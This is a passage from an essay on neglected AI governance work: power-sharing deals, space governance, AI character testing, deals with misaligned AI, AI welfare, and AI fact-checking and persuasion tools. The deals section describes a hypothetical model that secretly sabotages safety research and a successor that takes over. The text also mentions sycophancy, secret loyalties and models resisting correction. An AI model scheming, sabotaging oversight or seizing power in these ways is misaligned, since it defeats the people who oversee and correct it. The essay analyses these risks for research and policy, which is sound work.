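The last point is known as the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing fair rules without knowing one's own place in society. A simple model shows why it matters. Two countries compete, and the winner gets all the gains from AI. Each country values a share of the gains by its square root, so a quarter of the gains is worth half as much as the whole. A country with a 50% chance of winning should then accept any guaranteed share above 25%, because 0.5² = 0.25. If both have that chance, an equal split suits them both. Once one country has a 95% chance, it will refuse any share below about 90%, because 0.95² ≈ 0.90. A deal is still possible, but the weaker country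 gets less than a tenth.

The early deal could also fail. In the model, if each country believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each demands at least 56% of the gains, and no split can satisfy both. Not knowing who will win therefore helps only if the leaders on both sides admit that they might lose. The weaker side also needs a treaty that will still bind the winner afterwards, which is harder to agree on than a principle.

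MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours another reason for starting early. He said he attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and then saw how influential the first foundational work on misaligned AI became. One success is limited evidence, since early work on other subjects may have had no influence and been forgotten. But it shows that a small group can shape how a much larger field later thinks about a problem.

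The case for waiting is strong for technical details but weak for anything that needs consent. Future AI could calculate the best rate of tax on its own revenue, but someone has to persuade countries to share that revenue before one of them takes the lead. Leaving everything until later also means trusting whoever ends up controlling the best AI to ask it how to share power and then follow its advice, even though we can't yet identify who that will be.

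### Is political will the real shortage?

Some people who lobby governments on AI think the main obstacle is a lack of political will, rather than whether research happens now or later. Governments have been slow to adopt even cheap measures with long-standing support, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so another paper on institutions after AGI might go unread. These lobbyists think it is most useful to explain repeatedly to ministers and legislators what AI companies are trying to build, because politicians who understood it would have their own reasons to resist losing power to a few companies.

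This is a good objection to more papers on a settled question. It applies less here, because supporters of action don't yet know what to request. A minister who became convinced of the risk of gradual disempowerment tomorrow would find no agreed bill to introduce. Even lobbyists who raise the objection usually make an exception for open questions. Raising alarm without a proposal can also do harm, for example by persuading a government to race for AGI so that its own country ends up with the capital.

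The two kinds of work depend on each other, and some proposals are ready for both. A finance ministry could estimate the cost of a small dividend fund this year, and diplomats could ask for a renewal clause in the next agreement on AI. Making these proposals would also test the lobbyists' claim, because if ministers understood them and still refused, more research would be unlikely to change their decision.

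### What would staff the field

This work needs specialists who seldom share an employer. Public finance experts would design the funds and taxes, and constitutional lawyers would write the renewal clauses. Political scientists who study oil states know which institutions survived sudden wealth. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to add sociologists and historians of technology, who could work out how people would resist or adapt. Machine-learning researchers would have to tell the others which tasks AI can do now and will probably do next, or the others may design institutions for the wrong technology.

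They would need full-time posts that last for years. A reasonable start would be a team of five for each of the three design problems (income, votes and lock-in). At the $200,000 per person assumed earlier for Longview's grants, 15 people would cost $3 million a year. Each team should produce something an institution can try, such as a draft law for a fund, a trial of AI delegates in a town, or model clauses for a treaty. A statistical office could add a few people to track the warning signs, including the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work and the number of official decisions that no human reviews.

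Above all, the field lacks a client, meaning someone with authority who has asked for the results and has to respond to them. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors were the client for the panel on AI and the economy, which is one reason its report reads like advice, unlike the workshop talks, which read like research. A finance ministry is the natural client for the work on income, and an electoral commission or parliamentary committee for the work on votes. Foreign ministries would have to commission the treaty clauses. None of these bodies needs to believe that disempowerment is likely to have a reason to commission the work. For example, a finance ministry that depends on taxing wages already has a reason to ask what it would do if wages fell.

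## Space governance, AI character, deals with AI systems and AI welfare

The lists published since 2024 also include four smaller gaps: rules for the use of space, independent tests of how AI models behave, deals with AI systems that may be misaligned, and the welfare of AI systems. They are smaller in that about five people could make a real start on any one of them.

### Space governance

Space governance covers the rules on who may use, own or build things beyond Earth. Much of it is routine, such as preventing satellite collisions. The neglected part concerns what happens if AI makes it possible to build whole industries in space.

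Falling launch costs are one reason to think about space governance now. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the cost of putting a kilogram into space has fallen from roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX is aiming for around $10. Launching 100 tonnes of factory equipment would have cost $5 billion at the Shuttle's price, but would cost $1 million at $10 a kilogram.

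If robots could then build more factories out of material from the Moon or asteroids, whoever started first might stay ahead. An industry that doubles in size every year will always be eight times as large as a rival that starts three years later from the same initial size and grows just as fast. The first will have 89% of their combined total. Forethought worries that such a lead could bring lasting dominance without violence, and arguably without any breach of international law.

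Other effects could come sooner. Data centres in orbit might change who leads the race to build AI, or make a treaty on AI harder to enforce. Early rules on mining the Moon could also set precedents for everything further away, and almost all the resources people could ever use lie outside the solar system. According to the Belfer Center's *New space race*, the United States and China are already competing for the Moon, mainly its south pole, which probably has water ice, and arriving first can bring influence over who gets access later.

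But a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that there is room for so much growth on Earth that one actor could gain a decisive lead without leaving it. Forethought's related doubt about the project is that space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion. By then, better AI advisers could presumably help write the rules. This doubt applies more to factories on asteroids than to data centres in orbit, which don't need self-replicating industry.

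In March 2026 Forethought was running a six-month fellowship on space governance, with three full-time scholars and the equivalent of one to two more full-time people doing support and research, including experts in space law. That is 2 to 2.5 person-years of work. Established space organisations mostly employ people to work on other questions. For example, the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Space Sustainability Research Fellowship* offered two places of up to four months each to study the role of private companies in governing space safety and traffic. An earlier non-profit, the Center for Space Governance, set out to study the long-term questions and build a field around them.

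No officials are responsible for this subject because AI regulators deal with companies on Earth, and the officials who negotiate about space have no particular duty to consider AI. Changing space agreements is also slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) warns that formally amending the Outer Space Treaty, the main agreement on space, could take a decade, and recommends that the United States seek changes to existing United Nations guidelines as a faster route. Guidelines are easier to agree on partly because they are not binding, so they would do little to restrain a country that was already far ahead.

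Forethought proposes a "CSET for space", named after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The new organization would study how AI and space affect each other, and perhaps argue against the interests of space companies, which Forethought believes spend tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying. Forethought's tentative policy ideas include a thorough review of every payload bound for beyond Earth orbit, and a ban on interstellar travel until there is a way to govern it or a fixed date such as 2100.

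The first team to work on space governance should probably work out when space would begin to matter, rather than study interstellar travel. It could publish a short list of warning signs, such as a robot factory that makes most of its own parts. If the team found that space would not matter until late, it could leave the governance of orbital data centres to AI regulators and shut down.

### AI character

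Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* uses "character" to mean how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic an AI system is, and in what circumstances. Character matters more in a popular model than in a person because the same model talks to millions of people. A doctor who flatters patients misleads a few hundred of them, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o affected users everywhere when it became sycophantic.

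*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) argues that customers' preference for the most useful model only loosely constrains how developers shape a model's character, that some easy changes would bring large benefits, and that early choices may persist. Today's methods for shaping character may not work on superintelligence. The benefits would then mostly end when superintelligence arrived, but a model that refused to help with a coup before then would still have been worth having.

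Much of the work is checking whether models follow their developers' published specifications. OpenAI does some of this itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts that cover 225 clauses of the company's specification. Another OpenAI model grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

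Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they weight trivial and serious failures equally. The prompts are also simple everyday requests that don't try to trick the model, and there are fewer than three per clause, which is too few to find rare failures. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 conversations, three prompts have a 0.3% chance of revealing it. A tester would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

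Academics have tested several companies' models at once. *SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to write test prompts and another to judge the answers of 16 models from six developers. It found gaps in consistency of up to 20%, even when each company's own model was the judge. An earlier version, *SpecEval* (2025), found that Anthropic's models followed their specification most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. Outsiders can evidently do this work cheaply and without a developer's permission. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and a research group that has published its method has little reason to repeat the tests for every new model.

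Alan Chan of GovAI reported in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specifications, so testers have no clear standard for most other companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to send their specifications to the European AI Office and may also require them to document how well their models follow the parts related to systemic risks. Failing to obey the law isn't one of the risks the code specifies. No one outside the companies is responsible for how well models follow their specifications. Chan suggests that each company make one named employee responsible for this.

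People have paid little attention even to what a good character for an AI would be. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) addresses what may be one of the most consequential uses of AI, but its author had spent only a couple of days on it.

Forethought wants an independent organisation to test models in realistic conditions, such as long conversations with real people and tasks involving several AI systems. A first team might have two engineers to run the tests, someone to recruit participants, a lawyer to write high-stakes cases, and an editor to publish results within weeks of each major release. The team should review the specifications as well as the models. Chan warns that pressure to score well could lead companies to make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones, and a model can easily follow an undemanding specification. A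 high score also wouldn't rule out a secret loyalty, since no company would publish one in its specification.

### Deals with AI systems

A model might be misaligned but not yet capable enough to seize power. Some researchers want to offer such a model something in exchange for admitting its misalignment and helping to make later models safe. The best-known proposal, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, begins with an invented AI company in March 2028. The company's model has automated software engineering and secretly has goals of its own. It knows it can't take over, so it mostly does its job but sabotages safety research when it can do so unnoticed. In December the company deploys a more capable model, also misaligned, which eventually takes over.

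The first model loses in this story too, because its successor probably doesn't share its goals. The first model might therefore accept payment to demonstrate its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report the security holes it has found. The company would donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests. The foundation could spend it on harmless things the model wanted, such as computing time or a favourite cause. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its word.

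The model would have good reasons to doubt such an offer. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks its promise. It would have to confess now but would be paid much later. Researchers sometimes teach models false facts on purpose, so a real offer could look like an experiment. By default, the model also forgets the negotiation, while the company keeps whatever it learned.

The less a model trusts a company to keep a deal, the more the company has to offer. Suppose a model thinks it has a 1% chance of getting everything it wants if it stays silent, and values a share of that in proportion to its size. If it fully trusted the company, it should accept any offer above 1%. If it thought there was only a 5% chance that the company would keep its word, it would hold out for more than 20% (0.01 ÷ 0.05). Redwood Research adds that a very generous offer may be harder to believe,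 so it seems better to make a modest offer more credible than to raise it. Models that want little, or care much less about each further gain, could be satisfied with less.

An outside broker would help because the model would have to trust the broker instead of the company that is about to replace it. Independent trustees could hold the money where the company couldn't take it back. Forethought suggests the broker should never lie to AI systems and should make small deals, keep them and publicise them. Later models could then learn about that record from their training data. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* on the Alignment Forum suggested also letting the model think the offer over in notes that the company demonstrably can't read. Otherwise, merely considering a confession might give the model away.

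A broker still can't reach the model without the developer's help. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a developer could train its models to refuse deals, or make it impossible for outsiders to prove who they are. A commenter on that post objected that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for humanity, and that governments would strongly disapprove of anyone who bargained with a system known to be misaligned. The post's author agreed that companies lack this authority and would be happy for governments to negotiate instead.

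The post also questions whether there would be much to trade. If AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between models that people can control without a deal and models powerful enough to refuse one. The author thinks credibility is an easier problem than earlier writers thought, and favours deals that both sides can complete soon and check.

False confessions are another difficulty, since an aligned model might claim to be misaligned if confessing is rewarded. Evidence that the model hid an ability wouldn't settle whether its confession is true. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), concealing a capability is not evidence of misalignment. The broker would do better to reward something it can test, such as a working demonstration of sabotage that the company's monitors had missed.

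Hardly anyone seems to do this work full time. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a reading list on LessWrong, has ten posts, all from 2025, and Cleo Nardo and Lukas Finnveden wrote half of them. Anthropic has made internal commitments on keeping promises and on discretionary compute, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year's work on AI consciousness and welfare. These could become part of a system for deals, but *Agenda*, a post about trading with partly misaligned AI systems, argues that the infrastructure for this doesn't exist yet. AI developers are the obvious ones to take on this work, but a company with a profitable model has little commercial reason to pay for proof that the model is dangerous.

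A first team would need a contract lawyer, two or three machine-learning researchers and someone developers trust. The researchers could train test models to have hidden goals, then vary who makes the offer and how soon payment arrives, and measure how often the models disclose those goals. Meanwhile, the lawyer could draft the trust. The hardest task would be persuading one developer to let the team make a small, real offer to a current model.

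### AI welfare

Redwood Research expects offers to be more credible if companies show concern for their models' welfare. Most people who work on AI welfare, though, do so because AI systems themselves might have interests that count morally. If a system can suffer, for instance, it may be wrong to make it suffer even if no human is affected.

There is no generally accepted test for consciousness in AI. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, cites an influential 2024 argument by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues. They argued that AI systems with consciousness or strong agency are a realistic possibility within a few years, and that companies should start to prepare.

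One reason not to wait for proof that AI systems can suffer is how many of them there could be. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calculates that there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds" by the early 2030s. With 200 million digital minds and a 1% chance that they can suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 2 million. But Shiller counts systems by visible traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and a system could have these and feel nothing. He also thinks today's systems probably don't qualify for moral concern on most mainstream theories.

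More organisations employ people to work on AI welfare than on space governance, AI character or deals with AI systems. Futurism's *Anthropic and DeepMind Now Quietly Investigating AI Consciousness* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have hired experts to study machine consciousness and AI welfare. DeepMind's recruits include the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Anthropic has a team for what it calls model welfare. The company's first researcher on the subject was Kyle Fish, who had helped found the non-profit Eleos AI, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*.

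Long now runs Eleos AI, which did a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The think tank Rethink Priorities, where Shiller works, has an AI Cognition Initiative. Cameron Berg founded the non-profit Reciprocal Research to study whether AI could be conscious. The field is still small. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that about 30 people took part in Eleos AI's workshop for the field's key thinkers in early 2025.

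Anthropic has also taken some precautions that take little effort. It lets some models end persistently abusive conversations, and from 12 November 2026 its usage policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Elgan (2026) reports with some scorn in *Is AI conscious?*.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that current experiments can reveal much. *Does Treating AI as a Conscious Entity Make It More Dangerous?*, in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, describes one experiment by Berg and a colleague. They found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to phrases about contentment or fear, then switched these patterns on while the models read descriptions of two arbitrary environments. The models later tended to prefer the environment paired with the pleasant pattern, even when the two descriptions were identical. Berg accepts that this doesn't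 show the models felt anything. Seth finds the result unsurprising, because models learn from human writing what emotions look like and how people react to them.

Seth's criticism is a good reason not to treat such results as signs of feeling. It is also a reason to look for better tests, and Seth would like more research on what consciousness depends on. He worries more about wrongly attributing consciousness to AI, which could waste resources, distress users and weaken control of AI systems.

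Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, goes further in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), stating flatly that AI systems are not conscious. He objects to Anthropic describing Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain in the document it uses to shape Claude's values. He thinks a model trained on such a document could come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and might then be impossible to control.

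Some evidence suggests that concern for AI systems could complicate safety. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five leading models showed consideration for other AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most, for example by supporting another agent that expressed distress. Cassel and colleagues note that such consideration could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other. But they measured only behaviour and didn't test whether Anthropic's statements about moral status caused Claude's consideration for other models.

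It is fair to call legal rights for AI premature, since they would have serious drawbacks and be hard to reverse. That objection is weak when applied to a few dozen researchers and a button that ends abusive conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch wants precautions in proportion to the probability that a system is conscious. On that principle, today's small effort is defensible even if the probability is low. Training models to regard their own moral status as an open question is harder to judge, because if Suleyman is right, it could do a lot of harm even if few people work on it.

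AI welfare therefore needs an independent body to take charge of it more than it needs staff. A company that decides whether its own product can suffer has a conflict of interest. If it finds that the product can suffer, it might have to change or withdraw it, while vague hints that the product might be conscious attract publicity. Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind want continuing public deliberation at the centre of such decisions, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, but no public body is responsible for organising it.

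A first team outside the companies could repeat Eleos AI's evaluation for every leading developer's models, and state in advance what evidence would raise or lower its estimates. With a developer's help, it could also test Suleyman's claim by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training documents describe the model's moral status as uncertain. It would then compare how often each copy resisted shutdown or correction.

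## AI tools that help a society find out what is true

Collective epistemics is how well a society finds out what is true, whom to trust and what is likely to happen. A few programmers can build a working tool for this in a weekend, whereas on most of the other gaps people can't do much without the consent of a government or an AI developer. The social network X already runs one such tool for all its users. Getting people to use a tool and showing that it leaves them better informed are much harder than building it.

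### Why the tools aim at speakers

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools: context notes on any web page, reliability ratings for public figures, highlighting of manipulative wording, tests of whether AI systems are honest and unbiased, and a way to trace any claim to its original evidence. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people are willing to say in public rather than from helping individual readers. People have a reason to be careful about what they claim if they know others will check it.

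Suppose a false claim wins a politician 1,000 votes, and exposure would lose them 5,000. The claim gains votes on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. A tool that raised the chance from 10% to 30% would make honesty the better choice, even if most voters never used the tool and only heard about the results from journalists.

In a country where lying is so common that exposure would lose only 500 votes, the claim would gain more votes than it lost even if exposure were certain. Forethought describes these as two equilibria, one where people punish lies because they are rare and one where lies are too common to punish. It hopes that the right tools, introduced while AI is changing how people communicate, could tip a society towards honesty. That would make it harder to gain power by manipulating people's views, and easier to notice who is risking a catastrophe. But the example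 also shows a weakness in the argument, because better checking does little where people barely punish lies.

### Context notes written by AI

X's Community Notes show that some people do mind. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them. This only partly supports Forethought's argument, because an author who deletes one false post may still publish another the next day.

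Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. Forethought wants to extend the idea to the whole internet. An AI system would check whether a widely read page needed context, write a note with sources, and predict whether readers with different views would find it helpful. The reader's browser would display the note. Forethought estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents for a short post, which is trivial if thousands of people read the post.

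The largest AI writer on X is the Community Writer, built by staff of SpaceXAI, the company behind the network and the Grok AI models. Miller and colleagues, who work there, explain how it operates:

1. It collects posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking something like whether a post is true.
2. A statistical model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the program drops most of the others.
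3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
4. Other models reject weak drafts. One compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and another compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources.
5. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

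The Community Writer gets notes displayed on very few of the posts in its feeds. In four weeks of June 2026, its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. It drafted notes on 76,787 of them, submitted notes on 8,981 and had notes displayed on 946. Even so, across all its feeds, it produced 52% of the notes that X displayed to the public, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

Miller and colleagues regard AI notes as an addition to human ones, since the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. That is mostly right, but AI may also have displaced a tenth or more of human notes. If people wrote at most 48% of the larger total, as they did in June, their notes came to at most about 89% of the earlier volume (1.86 × 0.48). This estimate combines figures from different months.

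### Are the AI notes better?

The fairest independent trial is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they ran their own AI writer on X and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. Raters also said more often that the AI notes had good sources, and less often that they were biased.

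Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, because their program could access a post only after enough users had flagged it. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and received more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, but the difference in how many would qualify for display was not statistically significant.

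*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, finds a much larger advantage for AI. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 notes that AI writers produced over seven months, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But much of the difference could come from the choice of posts, because people write notes on anything, including large numbers of cryptocurrency scams, whereas AI writers work from posts that other users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's result is better evidence about the quality of the writing, and it suggests that AI has a modest advantage.

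In Li and Bakker's trial, 37% of critical ratings of AI notes called the note unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. More notes also require more ratings from volunteers who disagree with each other, and AI can't supply those volunteers. Most notes never receive enough ratings for a decision. R Street found that it took 304 ratings to produce one displayed AI note and 908 to produce one displayed human note.

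Some experiments use AI to help those volunteers agree on a text, which is a small-scale form of AI-mediated deliberation. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies X's collaborative notes, in which AI drafts a note on a flagged post, people rate it, and AI revises it based on their feedback. Another system, Supernotes, merges several proposed notes into one that should appeal to more people, though its designers tested it on recruited participants and not on a live platform. People can agree on a two-sentence note about a photograph far more easily than on a tax. Trials on harder subjects should check whether people on both sides still accept the text a week later, because a vague statement can win approval by hiding the disagreement.

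### Keeping score of a pundit

Context notes deal with one claim at a time, so they don't show readers how often a commentator has been wrong. Reliability tracking would give readers the commentator's whole record. An AI system would go through everything a public figure has said in public, pick out the claims and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a rating for each kind of claim, perhaps divided by topic, with the evidence behind it. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

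The Brier score is the standard measure of how accurate predictions are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table scores an invented pundit's predictions about an invented country.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
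|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts interest rates by 31 March | 90% | yes | 0.0100 |
| The finance minister is still in office on 30 April | 95% | yes | 0.0025 |
| Inflation is below 4% on 31 May | 90% | yes | 0.0100 |
| Parliament passes the budget by 30 June | 95% | yes | 0.0025 |
| The governing party wins the by-election on 15 July | 70% | no | 0.4900 |
| The national airline goes bankrupt by 31 August | 60% | no | 0.3600 |
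| Unemployment rises above 6% by 30 September | 80% | no | 0.6400 |
| The government falls by 31 October | 70% | no | 0.4900 |
| The currency loses a tenth of its value by 30 November | 60% | yes | 0.1600 |
| The country signs no new trade deal by 31 December | 90% | yes | 0.0100 |

The squared errors add up to 2.175, which gives a score of 0.2175, slightly better than always saying 50%. But five of the predictions were easy, and the pundit scores 0.007 on those. On the other five the score is 0.428, much worse than always saying 50%. Someone could therefore make the pundit look hopeless by scoring only the dramatic forecasts, or excellent by scoring only the easy ones.

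The pundit could also cheat by adding easy predictions, which the Brier score doesn't prevent. If twenty more statements of the obvious, each given a 95% chance, all came true, the score would improve to 0.074. The Brier score does reward honesty about any single prediction. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

Forethought suggests also measuring how interesting someone's claims are and whether they delete old ones. A stronger remedy is to compare the pundit with another forecaster on exactly the same questions. If the other forecaster agrees with the pundit on the easy five and says 40% for each of the hard five, that forecaster scores 0.104. If both then add the twenty obvious predictions, the pundit scores 0.074 and the other forecaster 0.036, so padding narrows the gap but can't change who scores better.

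Most pundits don't give probabilities. If a commentator says that a government "could well fall" and it survives, the squared error is 0.09 if the phrase meant 30% and 0.49 if it meant 70%. Forethought would average over the plausible meanings, so the score would depend on a judgment about language. People with bad ratings would have a strong motive to attack such judgments, and some might sue, so Forethought thinks anyone should be able to audit the method.

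### Public forecasts by AI

An AI system could provide a second forecast to compare with a person's. Given a question with a set date and a clear answer, such as whether inflation will be below 4% in May, it would gather news and past data, run a model several times, combine the answers and publish a probability before the event. Newspapers could print that probability beside a politician's prediction, and a reliability tracker could use it as a baseline.

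Good evidence about which forecaster is better takes a long time to collect. Suppose that certain events happen 70% of the time, and one service always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 80%. The first service's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take around 340 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error, so ten predictions are far too few to rank two forecasters this close, whether human or AI.

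Testing the system on past events is quicker but can mislead badly, because a model trained on last year's news may already contain the answers. Forecasts about rare disasters are hard to score, since there may be no second case. A public forecast can also change the outcome. If a trusted service gave a bank a 60% chance of failing, customers might withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

### Highlighting manipulative wording

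A text can mislead without making a false statement, for instance by quoting half a sentence or by citing a paper that found something else. Forethought's proposed highlighter would split any text into claims, fetch the cited sources, look for known tricks and pick the problems worth mentioning. The reader would see a faint underline with a one-line explanation.

Forethought assumes that checking a sentence takes five calls to a language model, each using 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Someone who reads 30 pages in an hour, with 20 sentences per page, would use three million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that, but a newspaper could check each article once for all its readers.

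False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose one sentence in 20 is misleading, and the tool catches 90% of misleading sentences but wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A page of 20 sentences would then have, on average, 0.9 correct flags and 1.9 wrong ones. Readers would soon ignore the flags or start to distrust honest writers. This is a good reason to offer the tool to authors first, as Forethought suggests. An author can dismiss a wrong flag in a second, and may correct a real mistake before anyone else reads it. A button that only checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence would have a narrower task and be easier to test.

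### What happens when AI does the persuading

All these tools may have to compete with AI systems that people use to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers from Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or AI persuader. The chats in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

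| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |
| Coached debaters, with AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The fourth experiment let people donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

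The last row of the table points to the probable cause. An AI persuader made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation at full speed, and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. The number of claims predicted how much people's attitudes changed better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also almost unable to notice inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong and the listener's sense of having heard lies was 0.05.

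AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to the conversation as part of a paid study, which a campaign can't arrange for millions of voters. One chat with a persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to change an election, but the effect may not wear off in people who talk to a chatbot every day.

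The findings are bad news for tools that rely on public shame. Context notes still work against public posts, and reliability tracking against named politicians, but neither reaches a private conversation with a chatbot, where no other readers can flag a false claim and the claim may never appear anywhere else. Notes are also slow. In R Street's data, the typical note that got a decision waited about six hours for it, enough time for an AI persuader to finish 25 conversations in a row with one person.

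A checker on the user's own device could reach it. Checking 37 claims at five model calls each would take 185,000 tokens, which would cost between 6 cents and $6 if three million tokens cost between $1 and $100. The company that runs the chatbot could do the same checks or limit how much the model writes at once, but it has little reason to do either if customers like the long answers. Independent tests of a model's honesty, which belong with AI character evaluation, would at least show which chatbots need monitoring.

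AI persuasion can also inform people. Some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An accurate model that made 37 claims could teach a voter a lot, so a persuader's speed is dangerous mainly when nobody requires its claims to be true.

### Would people trust the model?

A fact-checking tool needs the trust of people who disagree about politics, and early evidence that AI can earn it is mixed. Li and Bakker's AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The choice of sources may partly explain this gap. Their program cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while people cited it in 1.6% of theirs and relied much more on posts from X. An AI system that relies on established news outlets will probably seem neutral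 mainly to people who already trust those outlets.

X's rule that people with different views must approve each note protects against biased wording much better than against a biased choice of which posts to correct. Suppose two parties each publish 100 misleading posts, and an AI writer drafts accurate notes on 60 of one party's posts and 20 of the other's. If raters approve a tenth of the notes on each side, the public sees six corrections of one party and two of the other, even if raters found nothing wrong with any of the notes.

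A few systems could spread such a bias widely. In an early count reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible on X each day. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that a single bot had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception. Indicator also reports that the bots' setup biases which languages and topics they cover. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told Indicator that people clearly value the notes.

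The problem is worse because one company owns the network, the most prolific note writer and the model that drafts its notes. Grok 4, an earlier version of that model, sometimes consulted Elon Musk's views. SpaceXAI has published the writer's code, and X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can investigate a suspected bias. They could check whether the notes change when the party names are swapped in otherwise identical posts, much as an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would swap suppliers' names.

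One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that even a perfectly fair model would help, because half the public would think it left-wing and the other half right-wing. The reader proposed training a new model whose entire training data anyone could inspect. That would help researchers, but hardly any voters would read the data, and training a competitive model costs far more than building the tools. Letting people with opposing views approve the results seems more promising, since the public would be trusting a note they can read for themselves, but it works only while enough people on each side are willing to rate notes.

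The tools also depend on the journalists and fact-checkers they seem to replace. R Street found that AI note writers draw heavily on news agencies and fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact. If publishers and platforms stop paying for that work because AI notes are cheaper, the notes will have fewer reliable sources to cite.

### Why few people build these tools

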